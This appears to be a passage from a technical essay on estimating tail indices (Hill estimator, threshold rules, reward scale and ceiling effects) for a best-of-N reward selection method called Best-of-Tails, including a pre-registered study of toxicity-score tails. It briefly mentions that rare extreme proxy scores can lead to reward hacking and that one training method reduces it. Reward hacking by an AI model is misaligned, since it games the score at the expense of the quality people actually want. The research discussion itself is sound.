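A different formula cannot estimate the tail index much more accurately from the same seven values. Under an exact power law, the Cramér–Rao inequality sets a lower limit of ξ/√K on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate based on K log-ratios to the threshold. The Hill estimate already attains this limit. A smaller standard deviation requires either more values or a biased estimate, such as one that moves each prompt's κ towards the average over many prompts.

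If the power law held over the whole range of rewards, as the regret argument assumes, using all 50 responses would reduce the standard deviation from 38% to 14% of the true value. Choosing K = √N makes sense only if the power law holds just in the tail. In that case, the achievable accuracy depends on how quickly the distribution approaches a power law.

Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, describe this speed with a number β. They assume that

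|P(X > x) − C·x^(−1/ξ)| ≤ C′·x^(−(1+β)/ξ),

so a larger β means a closer match to the power law. Earlier work had shown that over all such distributions the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks as N^(−β/(2β+1)). Halving the error then takes 8 times as many responses for β = 1 and 16 times as many for β = 0.5, compared with 4 times for an exact power law. Carpentier and Kim proved that not knowing β makes matters slightly worse. The best achievable error then shrinks as if the sample had only N/ln(ln N) responses.

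These theorems describe how fast errors shrink as the sample grows, but they give almost no information about the size of the error at N = 50. Carpentier and Kim prove their lower bound only for samples of at least e^16, or about 8.9 million. Boucheron and Thomas give a simpler proof of a similar bound that applies from N = 1,097. Their bound shows that, for any estimator, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds a certain size with a probability of at least 15%. At N = 1,097, that size is less than a tenth of the true value, much smaller than the errors the gamma law implies. Novak (2014) also derives bounds for finite samples in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*. For a few dozen responses, the gamma law and the Cramér–Rao limit are more informative.

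The theory does show that some assumption about β, or a similar one, is unavoidable. Carpentier and Kim point out that if we assume only that the tail eventually becomes a power law, no rate of convergence holds for all such distributions. For any sample size, some distribution closely follows one power law over the observed range and a different one beyond it. The same problem affects honest confidence intervals. Carpentier and Kim's *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient* (2013) shows that an interval whose width adapts to an unknown β requires a test of β itself, which must use the same few tail values.

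## Choosing the threshold, and the bias that follows

The gamma law describes only chance error, because it assumes an exact power law above the threshold. Real distributions follow a power law only approximately, and the fit improves further out in the tail. Lowering the threshold reduces chance error by bringing more values into the Hill estimate, but the added values come from a region where the power law fits worse. This biases the estimate, and averaging over repeated samples does not remove the bias.

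### Why tails are power laws only far out

A heavy upper tail generally has the form

P(X > x) = x^(−1/ξ)·L(x),

where L(x) changes so slowly that L(2x)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Far out, L is almost constant and the tail is close to a power law. Closer in, L bends the tail.

Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, shows how distant "far out" can be. Its ξ is 1/6, and for large x

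P(X > x) ≈ 33.75·x^(−6)·(1 − 15.75/x²).

The bracket comes within 1% of 1 only at about x = 40, a level that one draw in 120 million exceeds. With 50 draws and K = 7, the threshold is typically about 1.1. The bracket is negative at that threshold, so the approximation is useless there.

The second-order condition describes how fast a distribution approaches its power law. Let U(t) be the level that one draw in t exceeds. Under an exact power law, U(tx)/U(t) = x^ξ, so events ten times rarer are always larger by the same factor, 10^ξ. For other heavy tails the ratio is slightly off, and the condition requires the discrepancy to shrink in a regular way:

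[U(tx)/U(t) − x^ξ]/A(t) → x^ξ·(x^ρ − 1)/ρ as t grows.

A(t) is the size of the discrepancy at rarity t. It shrinks roughly as t^ρ, where ρ is negative, so convergence is slow when ρ is near zero. Carpentier and Kim's β corresponds to −ρ. *Threshold selection in univariate extreme value analysis* (Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova, 2021) lists ρ = −2 for the Cauchy distribution and ρ = −1/3 for Student's t with six degrees of freedom. At ρ = −1/3, cutting the discrepancy to a tenth requires events a thousand times rarer.

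### The best K for two distributions

When K is large but still a small share of N, the Hill estimate has approximately

mean ξ + A(N/K)/(1 − ρ) and variance ξ²/K.

Raising K lowers the variance and usually increases the bias. Hsu and colleagues recommend a small K to limit the bias, but their formula for the estimate's large-sample distribution leaves out the bias term. Omitting that term is valid only if √K·A(N/K) shrinks to zero as N grows. With their choice of K = √N and A(t) = c·t^ρ, this product equals c·N^(1/4 + ρ/2), which shrinks only if ρ is below −1/2. The product grows for Student's t with six degrees of freedom.

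The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

ξ²/K + c²·(K/N)^(−2ρ)/(1 − ρ)².

Setting its derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best K:

K = [ξ²(1 − ρ)²/(−2ρc²)]^(1/(1−2ρ)) · N^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

The Fréchet family is a convenient case. It is the limiting distribution of the largest of many heavy-tailed draws, with P(X ≤ x) = exp(−x^(−1/ξ)). Solving for the level that one draw in t exceeds gives

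U(t) = [−ln(1 − 1/t)]^(−ξ) ≈ t^ξ·(1 − ξ/(2t)),

and therefore ρ = −1 and A(t) = ξ/(2t). The mean squared error becomes ξ²·[1/K + K²/(16N²)], and its minimum lies at K = 2·N^(2/3), whatever the value of ξ. For N = 50 that is 27, more than half the sample. The approximation is poor for so large a share, and a calculation with the exact Fréchet distribution puts the best K at about 20. By comparison, √N gives 7, and 5–10% of N gives two to five.

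For Student's t with six degrees of freedom, the same formula gives K = 5 at N = 50. Under the exact distribution, the best K is even smaller, at two or three. The table gives the root-mean-square error at N = 50 as a share of the true ξ.

| Distribution | ρ | Best K, approximate formula | Best K, exact distribution | Error at K = 3 | Error at K = 7 | Error at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
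| Fréchet, any ξ | −1 | 27 | 20 | 58% | 39% | 28% |
| Student's t, ξ = 1/6 | −1/3 | 5 | 2 or 3 | about 140% | about 200% | estimate undefined in one sample in ten |

The last entry occurs because the 21st largest of 50 draws from a distribution centred on zero is sometimes negative, and a negative threshold has no logarithm.

A K of √N is too small for the first distribution and too large for the second. With K = 7, the estimate for Student's t averages 0.46, nearly three times the true 0.17. Even with the best K, the typical error is larger than ξ. Choosing K well requires knowing c and ρ, which are harder to estimate than ξ. Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 threshold rules in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* and conclude that estimates of ρ are usually too noisy to be useful.

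The rules of thumb avoid the problem by setting K from N alone. According to the formula above, the best K grows as √N only if ρ = −1/2. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012), in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*, know of no formal derivation of the √N rule. They consider fixed fractions, such as the top 10%, theoretically inappropriate, because K/N does not shrink as N grows and the bias never disappears. A third rule in their review, N^(2/3)/ln(ln N), gives K ≈ 10 at N = 50.

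### Fifty normal scores

Normally distributed scores are a natural test case, because many small influences on a score add up to a roughly normal distribution. A normal distribution has ξ = 0, so a good estimate should be close to zero.

The average Hill estimate follows from the distribution's quantiles. If Q(u) is the level exceeded with probability u, and b = K/N, then McElroy and Nagaraja (2016), in *Tail index estimation with a fixed tuning parameter fraction*, show that in large samples the estimate settles at

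(1/b)·∫ ln Q(u) du − ln Q(b), with u running from 0 to b.

For a standard normal distribution and b = 7/50, this is 0.35. In a sample of 50, the share of the distribution above the threshold varies from sample to sample, and averaging over that variation raises the figure to 0.39. McElroy and Nagaraja had the same difficulty in their simulations, which used 100 to 10,000 values. The large-sample formula matched the variance well even in small samples, but it matched the bias well only in larger ones.

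An estimate of 0.39 would indicate a power law with a tail exponent of about 2.6. Such a distribution has finite variance but occasionally produces scores far above all the others, which a normal distribution practically never does. The next table gives the average estimate for standard normal scores under two rules for K.

| N | K = √N | Average estimate | K = 10% of N | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
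| 50 | 7 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.24 | 26 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.18 | 102 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.29 |

Under the √N rule, the estimate falls by half between N = 50 and N = 1,024, even though the prompt, the language model and the reward model stay the same. The drop of 0.21 is larger than the standard deviation of the chance error at N = 50, which is about 0.13. For large N the average estimate is close to 1/ln N, so halving it again requires roughly squaring the number of responses. With a million responses, it would still be about 0.08.

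Confidence intervals don't protect against this bias because they account only for chance. An estimate of 0.39 from seven tail values has a gamma interval of 0.21 to 0.98, and an estimate of 0.18 from 32 values has an interval of 0.13 to 0.26. Neither interval includes the true value of 0, and the second also excludes the first estimate.

The Hill estimate gets even the sign wrong here. Belzile and Davison define a local index for each threshold, the value that best describes the tail just above it. For a normal distribution, this index approaches zero so slowly that it is negative at every threshold met in practice. At the typical threshold for N = 50 and K = 7, their formula gives about −0.34. An estimator that allows negative values would therefore tend to indicate a short tail where the Hill estimate indicates a heavy one.

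Using a fixed fraction of N leaves a bias that never goes away but hardly changes with N (last column). The persistent bias would be a serious fault in an estimate of ξ. For a warning that only has to compare prompts, though, a stable bias may be preferable to one that depends on how many responses the user sampled.

### What the drift does to a pivot

Best-of-Tails applies the Hill formula to the reciprocal of the endpoint gap, not to the raw scores, so these figures do not carry over directly. But κ can drift with N in the same way unless that reciprocal follows an exact power law. A pivot chosen at one sample size may then be wrong at another. Suppose κ for a typical prompt averaged 0.18 with 1,024 responses and 0.39 with 50. With the pivot fixed at 0.18, the same prompt would get α = 1.5 in the large sample and about 1.68 in the small one.

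Recomputing the median κ at each N, as one could with a stock of earlier prompts, removes any drift that all prompts share. But the drift depends on the shape of the distribution. For Student's t with six degrees of freedom, the average estimate falls from 0.46 at N = 50 to 0.27 at N = 1,024, while its ratio to the normal distribution's estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

The bias therefore makes prompts with different tails look more alike in small samples, where random error is also largest. At N = 50, the estimate averages 0.38 for exponentially distributed scores, which have ξ = 0 like normal ones, and 0.39 for an exact power law with ξ = 0.39. On average, the estimate can't distinguish normal, exponential and power-law scores in this case.

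### Hill plots

A Hill plot shows the estimate for every K. The user looks for a stretch where the curve levels off and reads the estimate there. If the tail follows an exact power law, the curve should fluctuate around a horizontal line. When K becomes too large, bias should pull the curve away from that line.

Neighbouring points on the curve share almost all their data. Under an exact power law, the correlation between the estimates at K and at a larger K′ is √(K/K′), which is 0.94 for 7 and 8 values and still 0.71 for 7 and 14. We should therefore expect runs of similar estimates, and they are weak evidence that the power law holds. Belzile and Davison compare the curve to a modified Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle, which has level stretches by chance.

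With 50 normal scores, the average tail-index estimate rises from about 0.23 at K = 2 to 0.50 at K = 10 without levelling off. In a single sample, chance error of about 0.13 can easily hide that slope or create a plateau.

Estimates can also disagree in larger samples. Scarrott and MacDonald examine daily rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado, at three thresholds suggested by the usual diagnostic plots. At 0.395 inches, with more than 1,000 days above the threshold, the Hill estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.7. The exponent is 2.4 at 0.85 inches and 2.6 at 1.2 inches, where 138 days remain. They also fit the generalised Pareto distribution, the limiting form from the first section, in which ξ can have either sign. At the highest threshold, this fit gives ξ = 0.003, while the Hill estimate is equivalent to ξ = 0.38. The generalised Pareto fit therefore indicates an essentially exponential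 tail, while the Hill estimate indicates a power law, much as with the normal scores.

Scarrott and MacDonald recall that the statistician Sidney Resnick called such graphs "Hill horror plots". Putting K on a logarithmic scale sometimes helps. But a selection rule that handles thousands of prompts needs an automatic procedure, because it could not rely on someone inspecting a plot for each.

### Automatic rules

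Some automatic rules estimate the mean squared error and minimise it. Peter Hall's 1990 bootstrap method draws many samples of m values from the data, with replacement, where m is smaller than N. For each K, it averages the squared difference between the Hill estimates in these samples and a preliminary estimate from the full data. The K with the smallest average is the best one for samples of size m. Multiplying this K by (N/m)^(2/3) adjusts it to the full sample, assuming ρ = −1.

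The preliminary estimate requires its own K, so the method for choosing K depends partly on a K chosen beforehand. Belzile and Davison set this preliminary K to 2√N and m to N^0.955, which gives 14 and 41 at N = 50. The result is sensitive to both choices.

The double bootstrap avoids the preliminary estimate by comparing two estimators with different biases. It finds the best K for artificial samples of two sizes, n₁ and n₁²/N, and extrapolates from these to N, so it doesn't need an assumed value of ρ either. Schneider and colleagues let the method choose n₁ from five candidates. At N = 50 the smallest candidate would be 19, and each sample in the second set would have seven values, some of them duplicates. Belzile and Davison warn that the extrapolation can produce a K that is zero or exceeds N.

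Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's rule, popular for network data, fits a power law to the values above each candidate threshold and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It then picks the threshold with the smallest such gap. Belzile and Davison cite a theoretical analysis showing that the rule tends to set the threshold too high, which leaves too few values and gives a larger error than the best K would. A related rule by Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries compares quantiles instead of cumulative distributions.

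Schneider and colleagues propose two further methods that leave no settings to the user. One minimises the inverse Hill statistic,

(4 − K)/(2K·ξ̂),

where ξ̂ is the Hill estimate from K values. As long as the log-ratios look exponential, the statistic tends to fall as K grows. When bias starts to push ξ̂ upwards, it rises. The statistic is positive below K = 4 and negative above, so the method always keeps at least five values if it can. Because the curve is jagged at small K, they recommend smoothing it first.

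This method does not remove the bias in the normal example. If we insert the average Hill estimates for 50 normal scores, the statistic is lowest at K = 9 or 10, where the average estimate is between 0.46 and 0.50, further from zero than the √N rule's result. The method fails here because it is designed to find where a power law breaks down, and normal scores do not follow a power law.

Their other method, SAMSEE, estimates the mean squared error as a smooth function of K. To estimate the bias, it averages the Hill estimates from K up to some large K* and subtracts the average of all the estimates up to K*. When ρ = −1, this difference is about half the bias, so the method doubles it. To estimate the variance, it uses a bias-corrected estimate of ξ.

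Schneider and colleagues compared their two methods with eight others, including the double bootstrap and the rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, on six heavy-tailed distributions. Their smallest samples had 150 values, three times as many as a prompt with 50 responses provides. For each method, they divided the typical error by the error of the best fixed K. SAMSEE's ratio stayed close to 1 throughout, including at N = 150, while the ranking of the other methods depended on the distribution and the sample size. The double bootstrap came close to SAMSEE only in the larger samples.

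A ratio of 1 means that a method loses little by not knowing the best K, but its estimate can still be inaccurate. In a separate comparison with an unstated sample size, SAMSEE had a root-mean-square error of 0.07 on a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 0.5. At N = 50, even the best fixed K has an error of about 0.14. On Student's t with six degrees of freedom, SAMSEE's estimates averaged 0.26, compared with a true value of 0.17, and had an error of 0.12. Supplying the true ρ reduced the error only to 0.09.

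Some of these rules did worse in other tests. A procedure by Drees and Kaufmann did about as well as SAMSEE in the small samples of Schneider and colleagues, but it usually returned no result with its default settings in Belzile and Davison's simulations. Belzile and Davison also applied 21 rules, nearly all based on the Hill estimate, to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The rules kept between 1 and 665 values, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.20 to 0.51.

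| Rule | Rainfall totals kept | Estimated ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's bootstrap | 131 | 0.32 |
| Double bootstrap | 28 | 0.24 |
| Clauset, Shalizi and Newman | 167 | 0.32 |
| SAMSEE | 62 | 0.29 |
| Drees and Kaufmann | 1 | 0.29 |
| Reiss and Thomas, squared-distance version | 548 | 0.51 |

The first four rules agree fairly well on ξ, though they keep very different numbers of values. Hill-based rules share the estimator's bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Generalised Pareto fits to the same rainfall data mostly gave lower estimates of ξ, from 0.07 to 0.24.

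Belzile and Davison found no rule that was clearly best in their own simulations. They argue that in most data the body of the distribution passes gradually into the tail, so no correct threshold exists. They suggest keeping at least about 20 values above the threshold whatever the sample size. The √N rule would need 400 responses to keep that many. With 50 responses, the top 20 values reach almost down to the median.

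## How the reward scale and its ceiling change the estimate

A tail index depends on the reward values as well as on how they rank the responses. Best-of-Tails needs rewards between 0 and 1, but many reward models produce raw scores with no ceiling. The user therefore has to choose how to convert them, and that choice can change the estimate of κ more than sampling error does.

### What κ measures

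In the standard notation of extreme value theory, a reward with the distribution from the regret argument, P(1 − r ≤ u) = u^(1/κ), has an index of ξ = −κ. The formula for κ is older than Best-of-Tails. Müller and Rufibach's *Smooth tail index estimation* describes an estimator by Michael Falk for distributions with a known endpoint, which uses the same formula with the opposite sign. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), a paper on choosing how many retrieved documents to show a language model, also assumes a negative index (ξ < 0) for bounded similarity scores.

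In that notation, an index of −0.1 describes a heavier tail than an index of −10, but Hsu and colleagues call κ = 0.1 light and κ = 10 heavy. The table shows the rewards under their assumed distribution.

| κ | Standard index ξ | Reward that half of responses exceed | Reward that 1 in 100 exceeds | Reward that 1 in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
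| 10 | −10 | 0.999 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

At κ = 10, no response can score much higher than the typical one, while at κ = 0.1, the best response in 10,000 scores about nine times as high.

Like the regret bound, this fits poorly with being more cautious when κ is large. Hsu and colleagues warn that rare, extreme proxy scores can lead to reward hacking. Yet when κ is small and high scores are rare, they compare finding a good response to finding a needle in a haystack, and recommend trusting the reward model so as not to miss it.

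Another argument for caution when κ is large is that a reward model may no longer distinguish good responses from excellent ones if its scores bunch near the maximum. This argument concerns saturation, which has little to do with rare extremes.

In a small sample, κ can't be used to distinguish the two situations, because one response very close to the ceiling can raise it as much as seven that are moderately close. Suppose that K = 7 and the threshold reward is 0.70. If one response scores 0.997 and the other six score barely above 0.70, κ is ln(100)/7, or 0.66. If all seven score about 0.845, κ is also 0.66.

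### Adding a constant to every score

The usual way to train a reward model is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, only the gap between scores matters here, so training leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary.

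An ordinary Hill estimate on raw scores depends on the reward scale's zero point. For top scores of 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.1 over a threshold of 3.0, the estimate is 0.15. Adding 10 to every score and to the threshold lowers it to 0.04, and subtracting 2 raises it to 0.38. Subtracting 2.9 raises it to 1.61, which would indicate a tail without a finite mean. Subtracting 3 or more makes the threshold zero or negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change the estimate, because the number cancels in the ratios of scores to threshold.

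Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the true index of a power-law tail, since the constant becomes negligible for large enough scores. But finite samples rarely contain scores that large. Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, simulated samples of 10,000 values from a power law with a tail exponent of 2.36 and shifted them by varying amounts. They chose K with the rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. Larger shifts left fewer values in the usable tail, made the estimates more scattered and moved their average away from the true exponent.

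Rácz and colleagues therefore estimate the shift together with K. For each K, they find the constant that makes the tail closest to a straight line on a log-log plot. This works well with 10,000 values, where the estimates averaged 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46 for true exponents of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. When there is no shift, however, the estimates scatter more than those from the simpler method, and with only a few dozen scores the extra scatter would probably be too large. They exclude very small K from their search, remarking that a Hill estimate based on, for example, five elements makes no sense.

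Another remedy is to subtract one of the sample's order statistics, such as the median, before applying the Hill formula. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024) reviews these estimators, which are called PORT estimators. Their results don't depend on the scale's zero point, but they do depend on which order statistic the user subtracts.

κ avoids the problem in another way. It uses only distances from the maximum, and these stay the same if the maximum shifts along with the scores. Instead of an arbitrary zero, the user has to supply a maximum.

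### The assumed maximum

The log-ratio in κ for a raw score s is ln((M − t)/(M − s)), where t is the threshold and M is the assumed maximum. The table applies this formula to the four scores above and to a second set of lower scores with twice the spread.

| Assumed maximum | κ for 4.0, 3.6, 3.3, 3.1 over 3.0 | κ for 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
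| 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 4.0 | infinite | 0.48 |

Hsu and colleagues use a pivot of 0.1 in their AlpacaFarm plot. With that pivot, the first prompt's α would be 1.43 if the maximum were 10 and 1.90 if it were 4.1.

No choice of pivot can correct for this, because the maximum also changes which prompt looks heavier-tailed. It is the second prompt when the maximum is 10 and the first when the maximum is 4.1.

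When the maximum is far away, κ is close to

(average excess of the top K scores over t)/(M − t).

This gives 0.5/7 = 0.07 for the first prompt with M = 10, close to the exact 0.08. In this range κ measures how spread out the top scores are, and a moderate error in M affects all prompts about equally. A pivot of 0.1 suggests that many prompts in the AlpacaFarm plot were in or near this range.

Hsu and colleagues don't explain how to find the maximum for a reward model whose scores have no ceiling. The largest score in the current batch doesn't work because the top response's gap is then zero and κ is infinite for every prompt. The highest score from a large stock of earlier responses is a better candidate, but it fails when the top new response, the one best-of-N selection would return, scores higher. The gap is then negative and has no logarithm.

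### Estimating the endpoint

Falk also proposed an estimator for an unknown endpoint, the negative Hill estimator. It uses the sample maximum in place of the endpoint and leaves the top score out of the average:

ξ̂ = (1/(K − 1)) · [ln((X(1) − X(2))/(X(1) − X(K+1))) + … + ln((X(1) − X(K))/(X(1) − X(K+1)))].

For the scores 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.1 above a threshold of 3.0, the estimate is −0.46, so κ is 0.46. The estimate doesn't require an assumed maximum, and shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change it.

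Müller and Rufibach report that the negative Hill estimator performs outstandingly when ξ is below −1/2. Its bias is large when ξ is closer to zero. If the scores above the threshold are uniform (ξ = −1), the estimate averages exactly −1. If they are exponential (ξ = 0), the estimate from seven tail values averages about −0.5, because the estimator uses the sample maximum as the upper endpoint and an exponential distribution has none. An estimator with this bias could hardly separate prompts on either side of a pivot of 0.1.

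One could also estimate the endpoint and use it in the formula for κ. Many endpoint estimators sometimes return a value below the sample maximum, which would make κ undefined. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) avoids this by adding a weighted sum of gaps between order statistics to the largest value. The method was designed for distributions with a finite endpoint and ξ = 0, and *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) extends it to negative ξ. The method needs no prior estimate of ξ. But the estimated endpoint may be only slightly above the largest score, where κ is most sensitive to changes in the endpoint. In the first example, moving the endpoint from 5 to 4.1 nearly triples κ.

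### Curved changes of scale

Shifting and stretching are linear changes, but some nonlinear changes also preserve the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores, for example, doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, but it exactly doubles the Hill estimate because ln(x²) = 2·ln(x).

Oceanographers meet the same difficulty. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed wave heights from the North Sea. The force of waves on an offshore platform is proportional to the square of their height, so an engineer could reasonably study either the height or its square. The heights gave ξ = −0.12, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to −0.06, and their squares gave ξ = 0.11, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.19. The first result implies that waves have a maximum possible height, while the second implies that they do not. The two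 estimates of the 100-year wave height were 14.7 and 16.3 metres.

In theory, the scales should agree on the type of tail here. Wadsworth and colleagues show that if ξ is zero or negative, raising the variable to a positive power leaves ξ unchanged. But this holds only in the limit, and a finite sample reflects the local index at the threshold, which the power does change. They therefore estimate the power as a fourth parameter, along with the tail's location, scale and shape. Seven tail values from one prompt are too few to estimate all four.

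A sigmoid is a natural way to turn raw scores into rewards between 0 and 1. It sets r = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so 1 − r = 1/(1 + e^s), and κ becomes

κ = (average of ln(1 + e^s) over the top K scores) − ln(1 + e^t).

For scores well above zero, ln(1 + e^s) is almost equal to s, so κ is close to the mean excess, the average amount by which the top K raw scores exceed the threshold. In the first example, the mean excess is 0.50 and κ is 0.48. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.50 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time.

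The mean excess measures spread and gives little information about tail shape. If the raw scores have an exponential tail, ξ is zero regardless of the spread, and κ estimates only the spread. Doubling every raw score roughly doubles κ. For normally distributed scores well above zero, κ averages about 0.52 standard deviations at N = 50 and K = 7, and about 0.39 standard deviations at N = 1,024 and K = 32.

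Real reward tails may be close to this case. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The body of each distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal distribution. If this holds for most prompts, differences in κ after a sigmoid would mainly reflect differences in standard deviation, and one can estimate the standard deviation from all N scores instead of seven.

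The sigmoid also brings back κ's dependence on the arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 6 from every score in the first example leaves the gaps between responses unchanged but lowers κ from 0.48 to 0.03, because the sigmoid is nearly flat for very negative scores.

Some changes of scale remove all the information from κ. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's score with the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. The paper uses this "calibrated reward" in training and reports that it reduces reward hacking. Without ties, calibrated rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model, so the true κ is always 1. If the shares come from the ranks within a single batch, the estimate is also constant. With K = 7 and the j-th best of N responses placed at 1 − j/(N + 1), the estimate is 0.86 for every prompt.

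The usefulness of κ thus depends on whether the gaps between scores mean anything. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. But Sriraman and Block argue that when people only compare pairs of responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering.

### A test on toxicity scores

The most detailed test of tail indices on language model output is *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), which examined whether ξ can distinguish models with the same average toxicity and equally bad worst cases. Four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and the classifier Detoxify gave every completion a toxicity probability. Zhou then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to each model's scores above a high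 threshold. Each estimate therefore describes one model's scores across many prompts, while κ describes many responses to one prompt.

Zhou pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before the full runs. A pair of models had to pass five gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal averages | 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal worst cases | 95% interval for the difference in the mean of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
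| Sample size | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each model |
| Goodness of fit | An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution at the 5% level |
| Threshold stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points either way |

The tolerances for the averages and worst cases apply on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the toxicity probability. A pair that passed all the gates counted as different in tail shape only if its ξ estimates differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

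The sample size follows from the large-sample standard error of the fitted index, (1 + ξ)/√n for n scores above the threshold. To detect a difference Δ between two models with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, each needs at least

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

For ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, n is about 1,570, which takes about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Halving Δ quadruples the required n. Zhou tested the rule on artificial data with known indices. With 1,500 values above the threshold, the two final criteria detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials and gave false alarms in at most 4% of trials with no difference. They detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 in only about 46% of trials, because roughly half the estimates then fall below the required minimum.

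The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference detectable with a given number of tail values. This difference is about 1.5 for seven values and about 0.7 for the 32 that Best-of-Tails uses at N = 1,024. These figures are rough because the formula assumes large samples and because κ has a smaller error if the ceiling is actually known. Still, with K = √N, a prompt would need 250,000 responses to pass Zhou's sample-size gate.

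Zhou first tried the method in a pilot with 2,000 prompts and one model, Qwen2.5-3B, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. With 100 scores above the threshold, ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise, a gap of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of only 0.009. Zhou presents the pilot as a false positive that the sample-size gate prevented. The requirement that intervals not overlap would also have prevented it, since the pilot's intervals ran from 0.24 to 1.00 and from 0.65 to 1.33.

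The full runs gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2 on the probability scale, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the fit failed for three of the four models. Zhou then converted the probabilities to logits.

| Model | ξ from probabilities, top 5% of scores | ξ from logits, top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
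| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

All four logit fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. The columns differ in threshold as well as scale, and the threshold also affects the estimate. On the probability scale, Mistral-Nemo's index changed from 1.21 for the top 5% to −1.01 for the top 1%.

Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the upper limit of the probability scale. This explains the index of −1.01, because scores that pile up below a ceiling look like a uniform distribution over a short range. Of Mistral-Nemo's top 1%, 14% had a probability above 0.9. But a ceiling should not produce a large positive index, which more likely comes from the low end of the scale. The average toxicity probability was only about 0.003, and for such small values the probability is almost exactly e raised to the power of the logit. A light, exponential tail in the logits, with ξ = 0 and a mean excess of 0.9, therefore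 becomes a very heavy power-law tail in the probabilities, with ξ = 0.9.

Three of Mistral-Nemo's completions received probabilities near the ceiling of 1: a violent scene (0.9956), a complaint about a football team (0.9951) and a quoted argument (0.9978). These scores are practically equal, but the largest distance from 1 is more than twice the smallest. In the formula for κ, a threshold of 0.9951 and a top score of 0.9978 would contribute a log-ratio of 0.80.

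**Threshold stability.** On logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and both final criteria only at the 97th percentile, where their estimates differed by 0.139. Moving the threshold changed Qwen's estimate by more than 0.05, so the result failed the stability gate. When Zhou varied the threshold from the 70th to the 98.5th percentile, each model's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, as large as the differences of interest.

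At the 99th percentile, the threshold Zhou used for the final comparison, only that same pair had equivalent averages and worst cases. The pair's indices differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the study found no sufficiently large effect in the one suitable pair, but this doesn't show that no such effect exists. Zhou also chose this threshold after seeing the data, which further weakens the evidence. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300 values, fewer than the 500 that the protocol requires.

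Zhou rescored the same completions by how improbable their words were according to Qwen2.5-3B. This score, the average negative log-probability per token, has no ceiling, so a ceiling could not explain a poor fit. The goodness-of-fit test still rejected the generalised Pareto distribution for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. Zhou found program code, website boilerplate and stray end markers among the highest scores, all unlike ordinary prose. Changing the scale cannot fix the poor fit when the tail mixes several kinds of text. A batch of responses to one prompt could have the same problem if a few of them break off early or switch to another format.

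## Estimators designed for small samples

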